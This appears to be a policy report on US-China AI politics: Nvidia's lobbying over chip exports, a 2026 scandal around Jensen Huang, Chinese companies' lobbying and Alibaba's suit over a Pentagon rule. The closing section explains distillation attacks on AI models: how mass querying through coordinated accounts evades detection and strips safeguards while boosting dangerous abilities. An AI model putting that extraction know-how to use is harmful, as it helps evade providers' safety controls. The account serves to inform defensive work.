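| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Gained permission | The trade truce and a 25% payment |
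| November 2026: remote-access rule | Lost overseas customers | The Megaspeed investigation |

In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and the press soon reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. But within days, during the tariff war, the administration imposed the restriction despite Huang's access to the president.

Huang met Trump again on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. The rare-earth shortage is the best explanation for why the policy changed so quickly, although the sequence looks like successful lobbying. American carmakers were running short of magnets, and the administration tied the licences to the rare-earth deal. Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip, though officials had a reason to present a concession as a bargain. The administration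 could use Nvidia's argument about dependence to defend the change.

The trade explanation is weaker for the H200. Trump and Xi agreed to their truce on 30 October 2025, more than five weeks before Trump announced the sales, and China did not publicly offer anything in return for them. Trump may still have hoped that the decision would help preserve the truce. He announced the sales five days after another meeting with Huang.

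Trump's own liking for deals that bring the government money also matters. He told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China before Huang bargained him down to 15%, and he took a larger cut on the H200. Given that preference, he might have allowed the sales without much persuasion, but someone had to propose them and assure him that the risk was acceptable. Huang was in a better position to do that than anyone else outside the government.

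The decision on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line of chips, shows the limits of chief executive Jensen Huang's influence. Before meeting Xi in October 2025, Trump said he might discuss the chips, which Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Senior advisers reportedly talked him out of it, and he then said that only American customers should have the most advanced ones.

Nvidia probably had substantial influence over the H200 decision and less over the H20 decision. It succeeded when its request also served another of Trump's goals. Personal access to Trump seems to have mattered more than the lobbying budget, though Nvidia's paid lobbyists may have had more effect in Congress, which dropped chip limits from the defence bill in December 2025.

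Anthropic has had no more success in influencing these decisions. It spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and supported tighter controls, but the rules became looser. The November 2026 rule on remote access moved policy closer to what Anthropic wanted, but the scandal around Nvidia and Megaspeed is a more obvious cause than Anthropic's lobbying.

Permission to sell has also been worth less than Nvidia hoped. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) cites documents showing that the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies, but early orders were few.

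### The Huang affair

American AI companies have disagreed over chip sales to China. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* supported export controls on advanced chips and called for more funding to enforce them. Nvidia, which sells those chips, criticized Anthropic's position and said American firms should focus on innovation. The next month, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

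Nvidia's board said the following week that it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, then reinstated him on 23 November. The shares opened 33% higher that day. Trump, who had called for Huang's return, took credit for it, telling CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump would not say whether he had called in to the board meeting, but *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Semafor report that he did.

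The board had asked the administration for an assurance about national security. Trump said the administration gave one, although the Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open. He also said the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. That does not establish that the relationship had done no harm to security, a question congressional investigators were only beginning to examine.

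Two House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. He told them that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy, and that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted chips, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He often said he did not know or could not recall the details.

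The most specific security concern comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority. It says Alice Huang had unmonitored access in China at least once to devices holding sensitive Nvidia business information, but it does not say she copied anything. The committees released the transcript on 4 December, according to ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).

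Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a private interview on 2 December. According to a committee summary, his account and that of CEO Jensen Huang appeared to contradict each other on several points (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*).

Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want some chips in its data centres examined, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Knowing about the investigation gave Huang a reason to be less categorical, though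 an investigation is not proof of smuggling.

By 5 December, the main claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials suspect it and Beijing denies it. Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | The Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. |
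| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang acknowledged it under oath, and US prosecutors have brought smuggling cases. |
| Nvidia knowingly broke export law | Huang denies it. |
| Chinese intelligence shaped Huang's views on export controls | Lawmakers have raised the possibility, but have published no proof. |

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, raised the last of these questions. He called Huang one of the strongest opponents of export controls and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion", according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. The question is reasonable, but Nvidia's lost sales are a simpler explanation for Huang's position. He also warned in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones. According to the House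 summary, his "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang began only in late 2023.

### The effect on advocates of trade

The scandal has damaged Nvidia's standing more in Congress than at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Political Wire's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Emboldening China Hawks* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the affair had awakened Republican hawks and emboldened Democrats. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre in Washington, considers tighter limits more likely in both Congress and the White House.

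Support for new limits was already growing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the three main chip bills earlier in 2026, including the Chip Security Act by a unanimous vote. The affair made it harder to oppose the bills on Nvidia's behalf. Chris MacKenzie, spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would now be "costly" for the White House to side with the company against Congress.

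The final defence bill will be a good test of how much has changed. If it still includes the chip limits this time, the scandal will probably be part of the reason, although the growing number of smuggling cases and concern about Chinese models would have helped too.

Trump's support has been more durable. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. But Trump's loyalty has not protected Nvidia's sales. His administration issued the remote-access rule four days after Huang resigned and kept it in force after Huang returned.

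Lutnick has also lost standing. Lawmakers blame his department for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, and Reuters reported that White House officials had discussed whether to push him out. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Nvidia's economic argument could still be right, because whether sales slow Huawei's progress does not depend on Huang's private life. But his credibility matters for claims that only Nvidia can check, such as where its chips go and how well it screens its customers. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether the country could trust such companies "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

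The affair may also make ordinary contact with China look riskier. It now gives American engineers another reason to decline when a Chinese company invites them to discuss safety tests, and their employers another reason to refuse permission.

### Business associations and summit delegations

The US-China Business Council, founded in 1973, represents about 270 American companies that do business with China. The American Chamber of Commerce in China, based in Beijing, and a separate American chamber in Shanghai represent companies operating in the country. All three favour stable relations and publish surveys of their members, which they use to press both governments for better conditions.

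Their complaints about export controls resemble Nvidia's. In the council's 2025 survey, about 40% of companies reported harm from US export controls, including lost sales and a reputation as unreliable suppliers. These groups also criticise Beijing's rules on moving data abroad and its preference for Chinese products in government purchasing, so they do not simply repeat Chinese views.

Ker Gibbs, a former president of the Shanghai chamber, told Politico that the Nvidia scandal "will be in the room" at the Shenzhen summit "even if semiconductors aren't discussed" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). US officials had said Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi. Gibbs's worry was probably common among people who had spent years arguing that commercial ties make the US-China relationship safer.

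The associations work mainly on market access, tariffs and regulation. They treat AI mostly as a business issue, such as which models their members may use in China and where they must store data. None of the three is known for work on AI accidents, loss of control or misuse. They could contribute to such work, because their members run factories, banks and logistics networks in both countries and could report how an AI incident spreads from one to the other.

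Executives who have traveled with presidents mostly went to sell things. About 30 joined Trump in Beijing in November 2017, when the two governments announced deals worth roughly $250 billion, many of them non-binding. Huang joined the May 2026 trip, but there is no public sign that he or the other executives helped bring about the agreement to hold AI talks.

In November 2023, the Business Council co-hosted a dinner for Xi in San Francisco on the same day that he and Biden agreed to the first official AI talks. But the executives there, including Apple's Tim Cook, had come to hear about China's economy and its treatment of foreign companies.

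Elon Musk is a partial exception. After visiting Beijing in mid-2023, he said he had talked with senior officials about AI risks and the need for oversight, and that he expected China to regulate AI. China had already published draft rules for generative AI that April, so he probably did not give officials the idea of regulating it. Musk also had business to protect, since Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai.

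AI developers have done more on safety. Altman called for cooperation with Chinese researchers in a video address to a Beijing conference in June 2023. That July and October, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss AI risks, the *Financial Times* reported in January 2024.

The American company that campaigns hardest against selling chips to China has taken part in safety exchanges with Chinese experts. Nvidia, the leading campaigner for the sales, has no comparable public record. It doesn't build the most capable models, so it has less to contribute to testing them. But it knows more than any other company about where the world's AI chips are, which would help with verification.

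## Alibaba's lawsuit and Chinese lobbying in Washington

Chinese technology companies also try to influence US policy, but none of their executives can call the president as Jensen Huang can, and many members of Congress regard the companies as arms of the Chinese state. They mainly want to stay off American blacklists, buy chips and keep selling to Americans. In June 2026 it became harder for them to hire lobbyists, because the Pentagon stopped giving contracts to companies that shared a lobbyist with a firm on its list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud business and makes the Qwen AI models, sued over the rule. In October a federal judge blocked it, but only for Alibaba.

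### How Chinese companies reach the US government

A foreign company may hire American lobbyists if the lobbyists disclose the work. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, has relied on them heavily, with mixed results. In March 2024, as Congress considered a bill to force ByteDance to sell the app, TikTok also urged its users to call their representatives. A House committee voted 50–0 for the bill the same day, and some members said the volume of calls had proved their point about the app's influence. President Biden signed the bill in April.

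Trump then delayed enforcement for a year. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept just under 20% of it. ByteDance did better than the law seemed to allow, but Trump's attitude to the app probably mattered more than the lobbyists. He had credited TikTok with helping him win young voters.

A Chinese company's US subsidiary can employ lobbyists, join trade associations and sue in its own name. It can't spend foreign money on American elections, though its American employees may fund a political committee. Belonging to a trade association offers some protection, but only while the other members accept the company. Politico reported that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, dropped TikTok in May 2024 after pressure from House Republican leaders.

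The best-known association of Chinese companies in the United States is the China General Chamber of Commerce–USA in New York, whose members include the American branches of Chinese state banks. It may hold events, survey its members and argue for better treatment, and it helps Chinese executives meet American officials and business leaders. It has had no visible success against export controls, and critics can easily dismiss it because some of its members are state-owned.

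Anyone, including a foreign company, can comment on a proposed federal rule. Huawei filed long comments with the Federal Communications Commission in 2018 and 2019 against a plan to stop telecoms companies from spending federal subsidies on its equipment, but the commission adopted the plan anyway. Comments have even less effect on chip controls, because Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirement that agencies consult the public first. The Commerce Department can put a rule into force and invite comments afterwards, as it did with the November rule on remote access to chips.

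Chinese companies have a better but inconsistent record in court. TikTok won injunctions against Trump's first attempt to ban it, in 2020, then lost a unanimous Supreme Court decision in January 2025. Huawei failed to overturn either the subsidy rule or a law against federal purchases of its equipment. The companies that challenged the Pentagon's list have done better, particularly in 2026.

The Chinese government has obtained more by negotiating than any of these methods has achieved. Its negotiators do not have to register under FARA, which exempts accredited diplomats and recognised foreign officials. They can also bargain with things that no company controls. A lobbyist could explain to Congress why the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries would hurt American suppliers, but the negotiators got the rule suspended by threatening the supply of rare earths.

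### Disclosure in practice

A lobbying firm registered under the LDA files a quarterly report on each client. The report lists the firm's income from the client to the nearest $10,000, the names of its lobbyists, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they approached. The firm does not have to name the officials its lobbyists met or describe what they asked for. A report might therefore show that a firm lobbied the Senate for Tencent on the defence bill, but not which clause Tencent objected to.

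FARA filings are much more detailed. An agent must register within ten days of taking on the work and submit a copy of the contract. Every six months, the agent reports money received and spent, political donations, and contacts with officials, often with names and dates. The agent must also label any material it distributes for the client and file a copy with the Justice Department. Deliberately breaking the law can bring up to five years in prison.

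Hikvision's experience shows why companies prefer to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) rather than the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Hikvision makes surveillance cameras, and its largest shareholder is a Chinese state defence group. The lobbying firm Mercury registered under FARA for its work for Hikvision's US subsidiary. In January 2021 a filing listed Barbara Boxer, a former Democratic senator, among those working for the company. Biden's inaugural committee said it would return her donation, and she gave up the assignment within days. An LDA report would also have named her, but it would not have used the term "foreign agent".

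Congress created the exemption for commercial clients when it passed the LDA in 1995, so that a foreign carmaker seeking a lower tariff would face roughly the same rules as an American one. The exemption does not apply if a foreign government is the principal beneficiary of the work, which is hard to determine when the client is a Chinese company. If Huawei's lobbyist persuades Congress to relax a chip rule, Huawei benefits first, but the change also serves China's national plan for self-sufficiency. The lobbyist initially decides whether the exemption applies, and the Justice Department may never review that decision.

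Several bills would narrow the exemption. The PAID OFF Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would deny it to agents working for certain interests from China and a few other countries. The Senate passed a milder bill the same year, but it did not become law in that Congress. It would have required lobbyists to name in their LDA reports any foreign government or party that took part in directing the lobbying. That would reveal the hidden involvement that worries officials only if lobbyists knew about it and admitted it. The PAID OFF Act would apply without such an admission, but a lobbyist seeking a customs ruling for a private toy exporter might then have to file as a foreign agent.

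### How much Chinese companies spend

ByteDance reported spending $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2023, $10.4 million in 2024 (when Congress passed the TikTok law) and $8.3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than Nvidia and Anthropic reported combined. However, most of the spending was on TikTok's future, and very little of the debate about TikTok concerned frontier AI models.

Huawei reported spending about $3 million on lobbying in 2019, the year Washington put it on the Entity List. More than half went to a single lobbyist, Michael Esposito, who advertised connections to Trump. Huawei spent about $3.6 million in 2021, when it also hired the Democratic lobbyist Tony Podesta. It remained on the list, and in early 2024 it closed its in-house lobbying operation in Washington. In recent years, Alibaba and Tencent have reported only a fraction of ByteDance's lobbying spending.

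Published totals for "Chinese lobbying" are often far higher because they include spending by state media. The American branch of CGTN, the state television network, files under FARA and reports its running costs, including studios and salaries. Axios calculated in 2021 that Chinese spending disclosed under FARA had risen from about $10 million in 2016 to nearly $64 million in 2020, with CGTN responsible for almost 80% of the 2020 figure. *China Daily* also reports payments to American newspapers that print its supplements. State media spend this money to influence the public, so it doesn't measure how hard Alibaba or ByteDance lobbied Congress.

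Adding companies' LDA reports to those of the outside firms they hire can count the same money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists normally includes payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same payments as income. LDA figures also leave out the cost of lawsuits, most advertising and general advice, so they understate what a company under threat may spend altogether.

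### The Chinese military companies list

The Pentagon's list originated in a 1998 law on companies linked to China's armed forces. The current version, from 2021, covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Pentagon must publish an updated list every year with a justification for each name.

The department can list a commercial company that is owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military, the security services or certain state bodies. It can also list a company that is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

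Congress greatly broadened the first ground in December 2024. It added companies "affiliated with" the named bodies and defined affiliation as a "close formal or informal association", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Those bodies include the industry ministry and the commission that manages state-owned enterprises. A large Chinese technology firm would find it hard to avoid any association with the ministry that regulates its industry, so much depends on how courts interpret "close".

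Congress has added penalties for listed companies. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with them, and from 2027 it can't buy their products through other suppliers either. Listed companies also lose access to some Energy Department support and federal research programmes. The list's June 2026 update added about 65 entities, bringing the total to around 200, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*.

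The list can also deter private companies from doing business with the firms on it. WuXi AppTec, a drug research company that the Pentagon listed in June, told the Washington court that customers had cancelled contracts within weeks, and the judge accepted that the harm was real.

### The lobbying-contractor ban

Section 851 of the defence law for fiscal year 2025 added the penalty that Alibaba challenged. It bars the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract with a company if that company, its parent or a subsidiary has a contract with a "covered lobbyist", meaning a person or firm that also lobbies for anyone on the Chinese military companies list.

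If a Washington firm helped a shipbuilder with Navy contracts and separately helped Alibaba with customs rules, the shipbuilder would lose its next Pentagon contract unless it dropped the firm or the firm dropped Alibaba. This would be true even if the two clients were unconnected and different staff served them. Almost every large lobbying firm in Washington has defence clients, if only because Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the firms had little doubt that they should keep those clients and drop Alibaba.

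The ban covers work that neither disclosure law would reveal. Covington's *New restrictions on defense contractors retaining outside consultants will take effect* (2026) notes that the statute borrows its definition of "lobbying activities" from the LDA but applies whether or not the lobbyist is registered. Behind-the-scenes research and planning can count. A contractor could therefore have a covered lobbyist even if it searched the public filings and found nothing.

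The Pentagon published its instructions on 29 June, a day before the ban began. They added little to the statute's wording, according to Inside Political Law's *Regulations issued for new restrictions on defense contractors retaining outside consultants* (2026). Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, noted that the instructions define Chinese military companies more broadly than the statute, so contractors might have to check consultants for clients that are not on the list. The statute protects contractors that make a reasonable inquiry, but a cautious contractor still has good reason to avoid a firm with any large Chinese client.

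### Alibaba's case, from February to October

In October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Congress that several more companies belonged on the list, including Alibaba, Baidu and the electric car maker BYD. The Pentagon released a new version on 13 February 2026. About an hour later, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, took it down at the Pentagon's request.

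The Pentagon gave no public reason. Trump was then preparing for his visit to Beijing, and the administration may have wanted to avoid a quarrel beforehand. The department published the updated list on 8 June, less than a month after the visit, which fits this explanation. If so, Alibaba owed its four-month reprieve to the timing of the visit rather than to its own lobbying. The department's one-sentence justification for listing WuXi was the same in June as in February, which suggests that it had not spent the interval improving its case, at least against that company.

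The Pentagon wrote that Alibaba was a military-civil fusion contributor because it was "indirectly affiliated with" the state assets commission and affiliated with the industry ministry. Alibaba denies taking part in military-civil fusion and says its products serve retail, logistics and business customers. It also says it sent the Pentagon written evidence and received no reply. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that made more specific allegations than the Pentagon had published. The memo alleged that Alibaba provided technical help to China's military and gave it access to customer data, which the company also denied.

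Alibaba and its US subsidiary sued the US Department of Defense in the federal court for northern California on 23 June. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, the companies argue that the department lacked evidence and ignored proper procedure, that the listing violated due process, and that the lobbying-contractor ban violated the First Amendment's protections for free speech and the right to petition the government.

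By the time the ban took effect a week later, Alibaba had no outside lobbyists left. *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that five firms dropped Alibaba and four dropped Tencent. Fortune (2026) reported that about two dozen individual lobbyists withdrew from the Alibaba account, while a source told Reuters that Alibaba had fired dozens of lobbyists itself. Both accounts could be true, since Alibaba and the firms may each have wanted to end the relationship first. Beijing responded to the blacklist by sanctioning ten American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026).

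On 5 July Judge Eumi Lee ordered the Pentagon to temporarily stop applying the ban to Alibaba. The court docket shows that government lawyers had agreed to this two days earlier, though news reports presented the order as a victory. The judge had not yet ruled on the constitutional questions. By agreeing, the Pentagon avoided a hearing at short notice and kept the ban in force for everyone else.

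To apply the order, the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) told contracting officers to ignore the ban for Alibaba Group Holding and Alibaba Group (U.S.), but to treat both as Chinese military companies "for all other purposes". The reprieve was to end when the judge decided the matter or 60 days after a hearing, whichever came first. Lee held the hearing on 27 August and issued the preliminary injunction 60 days later, on 26 October.

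*Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that the injunction bars the government from denying a Pentagon contract to a company because it, its parent or a subsidiary does business with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. The protection covers both contractors and lobbyists, because a right to hire lobbyists would be useless if lobbying firms still had to fear for their other clients.

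The ruling in Alibaba's case does not benefit Tencent, Baidu or BYD, so a defence contractor can still lose its defence business for hiring a firm that lobbies for both Alibaba and Tencent. Two BYD subsidiaries filed their own First Amendment case in September, and another judge could decide it differently.

The injunction also leaves Alibaba on the list. Lee will decide separately whether the Pentagon must remove it, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). Chelsey Tam, a Morningstar analyst, called the injunction "symbolic and procedural" because Alibaba does little business in the United States. That is a fair view of its effect on profits, but the injunction matters more politically because Alibaba can again pay lobbyists to argue to Congress and the administration that it does not belong on the list. It is unclear whether the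 large lobbying firms will return, since the injunction lasts only as long as the case and a firm that took Alibaba back might have to choose again whether to keep it after an appeal.

### Free speech and the security case

Alibaba's constitutional argument starts from lobbying's status as political speech. Congress attached such severe consequences to speaking for Alibaba that every lobbyist left, though it did not forbid the speech itself. American courts have long held that the government can't use contracts and benefits to pressure people into giving up speech that it could not ban outright. The Supreme Court applied a related principle in 2024, when it ruled that New York officials could not coerce insurers into cutting ties with the National Rifle Association because of its gun advocacy.

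Alibaba's nationality complicates the argument because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Alibaba's US subsidiary is an American company, which is probably why it joined the lawsuit. The lobbying firms whose speech the ban discourages are also American. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld the law because it accepted the government's worry about Chinese access to Americans' data.

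The Pentagon presents the ban as a limit Congress placed on the department's own purchases. The Department of War's *Section 851 Implementation*, a guide for contractors, gives the aim as protecting the integrity of the defence industry and its "trusted supply chains". Lobbyists can still work for Alibaba, and Alibaba can still use its own employees or a firm without defence clients. Governments often impose conditions on contractors that they could not impose on the public.

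The ban responds to a real security concern. A lobbyist for an arms maker may learn which programme is short of money, which component is late and what Congress has agreed to pay for. That information would interest Chinese intelligence, and the lobbyist might unintentionally pass some of it on. A firm that earns large fees from a Chinese client could also advise its defence clients less frankly about Chinese competition. Members of the House China committee urged the Pentagon to enforce the ban strictly (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*).

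But the ban fits these dangers poorly. It applies even if the shared firm works for the contractor only on tax or school lunches, or assigns separate teams to the two clients. It does not cover an accountant or public relations adviser who knows the contractor's secrets and also works for Alibaba, as long as that person does no lobbying. A narrower law could bar anyone with access to sensitive defence information from working for a listed company, or require firms to disclose such clients and keep work for them separate from work for defence contractors. Either would deal with leaks and still let Alibaba hire a lobbyist.

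The ban also makes a mistaken listing harder to correct, because the company loses many of the people who could help it persuade the Pentagon or Congress. The company can still sue, since courtroom work does not count as lobbying. But a court will consider only whether the department followed the law, while a member of Congress can consider whether the policy is wise.

The law as written looks harder to defend on speech grounds than Congress's general power to choose contractors would suggest. Judge Lee's order is consistent with this view but does not settle the question. To win a preliminary injunction in a California federal court, a plaintiff has to show that it is likely to succeed, or at least that it has raised serious questions and would suffer much more than the government from waiting. The final ruling could go the other way, and higher courts have been receptive to security arguments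 about China.

### Earlier challenges to Pentagon listings

Alibaba's attempt to leave the list depends on a different body of law, which other Chinese companies have been testing since 2021.

| Company | Business | Pentagon listing | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Phones | January 2021 | Injunction in March 2021, then removal |
| AMEC | Chipmaking equipment | January 2024 | Sued in August 2024; Pentagon removed it that December |
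| DJI | Drones | October 2022 | Lost in 2025; appeals court sent the case back in August 2026 |
| Hesai | Laser sensors for cars | January 2024 | Lost in 2025; won on appeal in August 2026 |
| WuXi AppTec | Drug research | June 2026 | Injunction in August 2026 |

Xiaomi won because the judge found that its designation probably lacked substantial evidence, as Dorsey's *Court calls into question securities restrictions* (2021) explains. The department had relied largely on a state award to Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Xiaomi was challenging its place on an older version of the list, which barred Americans from investing in the company. The government settled two months after the ruling and removed Xiaomi from the list.

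AMEC, which makes machines for chip factories, got off Pentagon lists twice without a court judgment. The Pentagon removed it from the older list in 2021, put it on the new one in 2024, and dropped it again four months after the company sued. A removal without a judgment sets no precedent for other companies, which may be one reason the department agreed to it.

WuXi's case resembles Xiaomi's. The Pentagon claimed that WuXi had indirect links to three Chinese bodies. For the first, it cited a 5.32% stake held by a fund connected to a state aircraft maker. For the other two, it cited five studies, or groups of studies, with universities under a defence science agency, and one study by a WuXi subsidiary with a military hospital. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found all three reasons deficient. The Washington court wrote that the Pentagon's justifications "stray from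 the record".

Judges normally defer heavily to the government on national security, and until 2026 that deference was enough to defeat companies' challenges under the current law. In 2025, a district judge rejected some of the Pentagon's reasons for listing DJI but upheld the listing on the basis of the rest. Lawyers at White & Case then warned that a challenger needed early preparation and the right factual record to overcome judges' deference.

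Garcia (2026), writing for the appeals court in Washington, partly reversed DJI's loss. The court did not dispute that judges should defer on security, but it objected that the Pentagon had given the lower court too little to defer to. It found "no publicly stated rationale" for the belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, according to Business Today's *China’s DJI May Get Exemption From Pentagon Drone Ban List* (2026). The lower court, which had relied only on unclassified documents, must now reconsider, and classified evidence might still support the listing.

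Hesai won a broader ruling. Garcia (2026) again wrote for a unanimous court, which held for the first time that companies on the list are entitled to due process before a designation becomes final, according to Akin's *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026). Akin represented Hesai and calls the decision a "landmark", but even a narrow reading helps Alibaba. If companies are entitled to a fair chance to respond, Alibaba's complaint that the Pentagon ignored its written evidence becomes more serious.

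These rulings do not bind Judge Lee, who sits in a different federal circuit. In August, Alibaba's lawyers sent her two recent decisions, probably from these cases. The broader definition of affiliation that Congress adopted in 2024 may also help the government, because the Pentagon no longer has to show that a ministry owns or controls Alibaba.

Companies have won mostly because the Pentagon explained its decisions badly or relied on weak evidence. No court has held that the department can't list Chinese technology companies, or cleared such a company of military ties after a full trial. After a loss, the department could gather better evidence and give the company a proper chance to reply, and the company might then return to the list and stay there. Lawsuits are therefore effective for correcting careless decisions but much less so for changing the policy behind them.

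### Lobbying on AI safety

The known lobbying by Chinese companies is mostly commercial and defensive. Its subjects include the TikTok law, children's online safety and data privacy for ByteDance; trade, e-commerce and the Pentagon's list for Alibaba and Tencent; and telecoms security and export controls for Huawei. Published accounts of their filings do not mention efforts to promote model testing, prevent loss of control of AI or set up an exchange of incident reports. Children's online safety concerns how an app affects its users and has little to do with the dangers that the two governments are discussing.

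The filings are not conclusive, because a lobbyist who writes "issues related to artificial intelligence" on an LDA report may have discussed safety tests, cloud computing or a chip bill. But a company that had put serious effort into AI safety would have had good reason to publicise it, since it would have looked better than arguing about blacklists.

Chinese developers have little to gain from raising AI safety cooperation in Washington. A company facing a ban will spend its money fighting the ban, and US officials would probably distrust its motives if it proposed shared testing. Alibaba signed voluntary safety commitments in China in 2024, but a lobbyist who mentioned them to Congress would soon face questions about the Chinese military.

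The lobbying-contractor ban has therefore done little harm to AI safety cooperation so far, because the lobbyists who left were not working on it. It need not prevent technical contact in future either. The LDA counts conversations with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials as lobbying, but generally not conversations with career engineers. Alibaba's researchers would not need a lobbyist to explain to CAISI's testers how they check a Qwen model for dangerous abilities, but they would need an invitation from an American official willing to defend meeting a company on the Pentagon's list.

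## Accusations of model copying and cyberattacks

In June 2026, the month Alibaba sued the Pentagon, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of copying its Claude models by extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, US security agencies had made similar accusations against six Chinese developers. Anthropic also says Chinese hackers have used its models to break into networks, and American officials worry about attacks that use Chinese models. Beijing rejects the copying accusations and accuses the United States of hacking.

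### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions and trains the student on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

The reasoning a teacher model writes out before it answers is especially valuable because the student model can learn the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

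DeepSeek has shown how much a model can learn from another model's answers. In January 2025 it trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems solved by its R1 model. One of the small models, based on a Qwen model, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone.

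Distillation does not give the student the teacher's weights, and the student learns little about subjects the collected answers do not cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style and impressed human raters, but barely improved on tasks missing from the copied data. The student also needs to be a capable model already, and building one takes a lot of computing power. Distillation therefore helps a company near the frontier much more than a newcomer.

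Distillation, or training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, doesn't copy most of the teacher's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and checks on customers' identities, are separate from the model, so training on its answers can't copy them. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests from examples of the teacher refusing, but a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep those examples. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation can improve a student's dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost any task.

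Providers have trouble recognising distillation because each request can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A business with an automated service or a university testing models might also send many similar requests.

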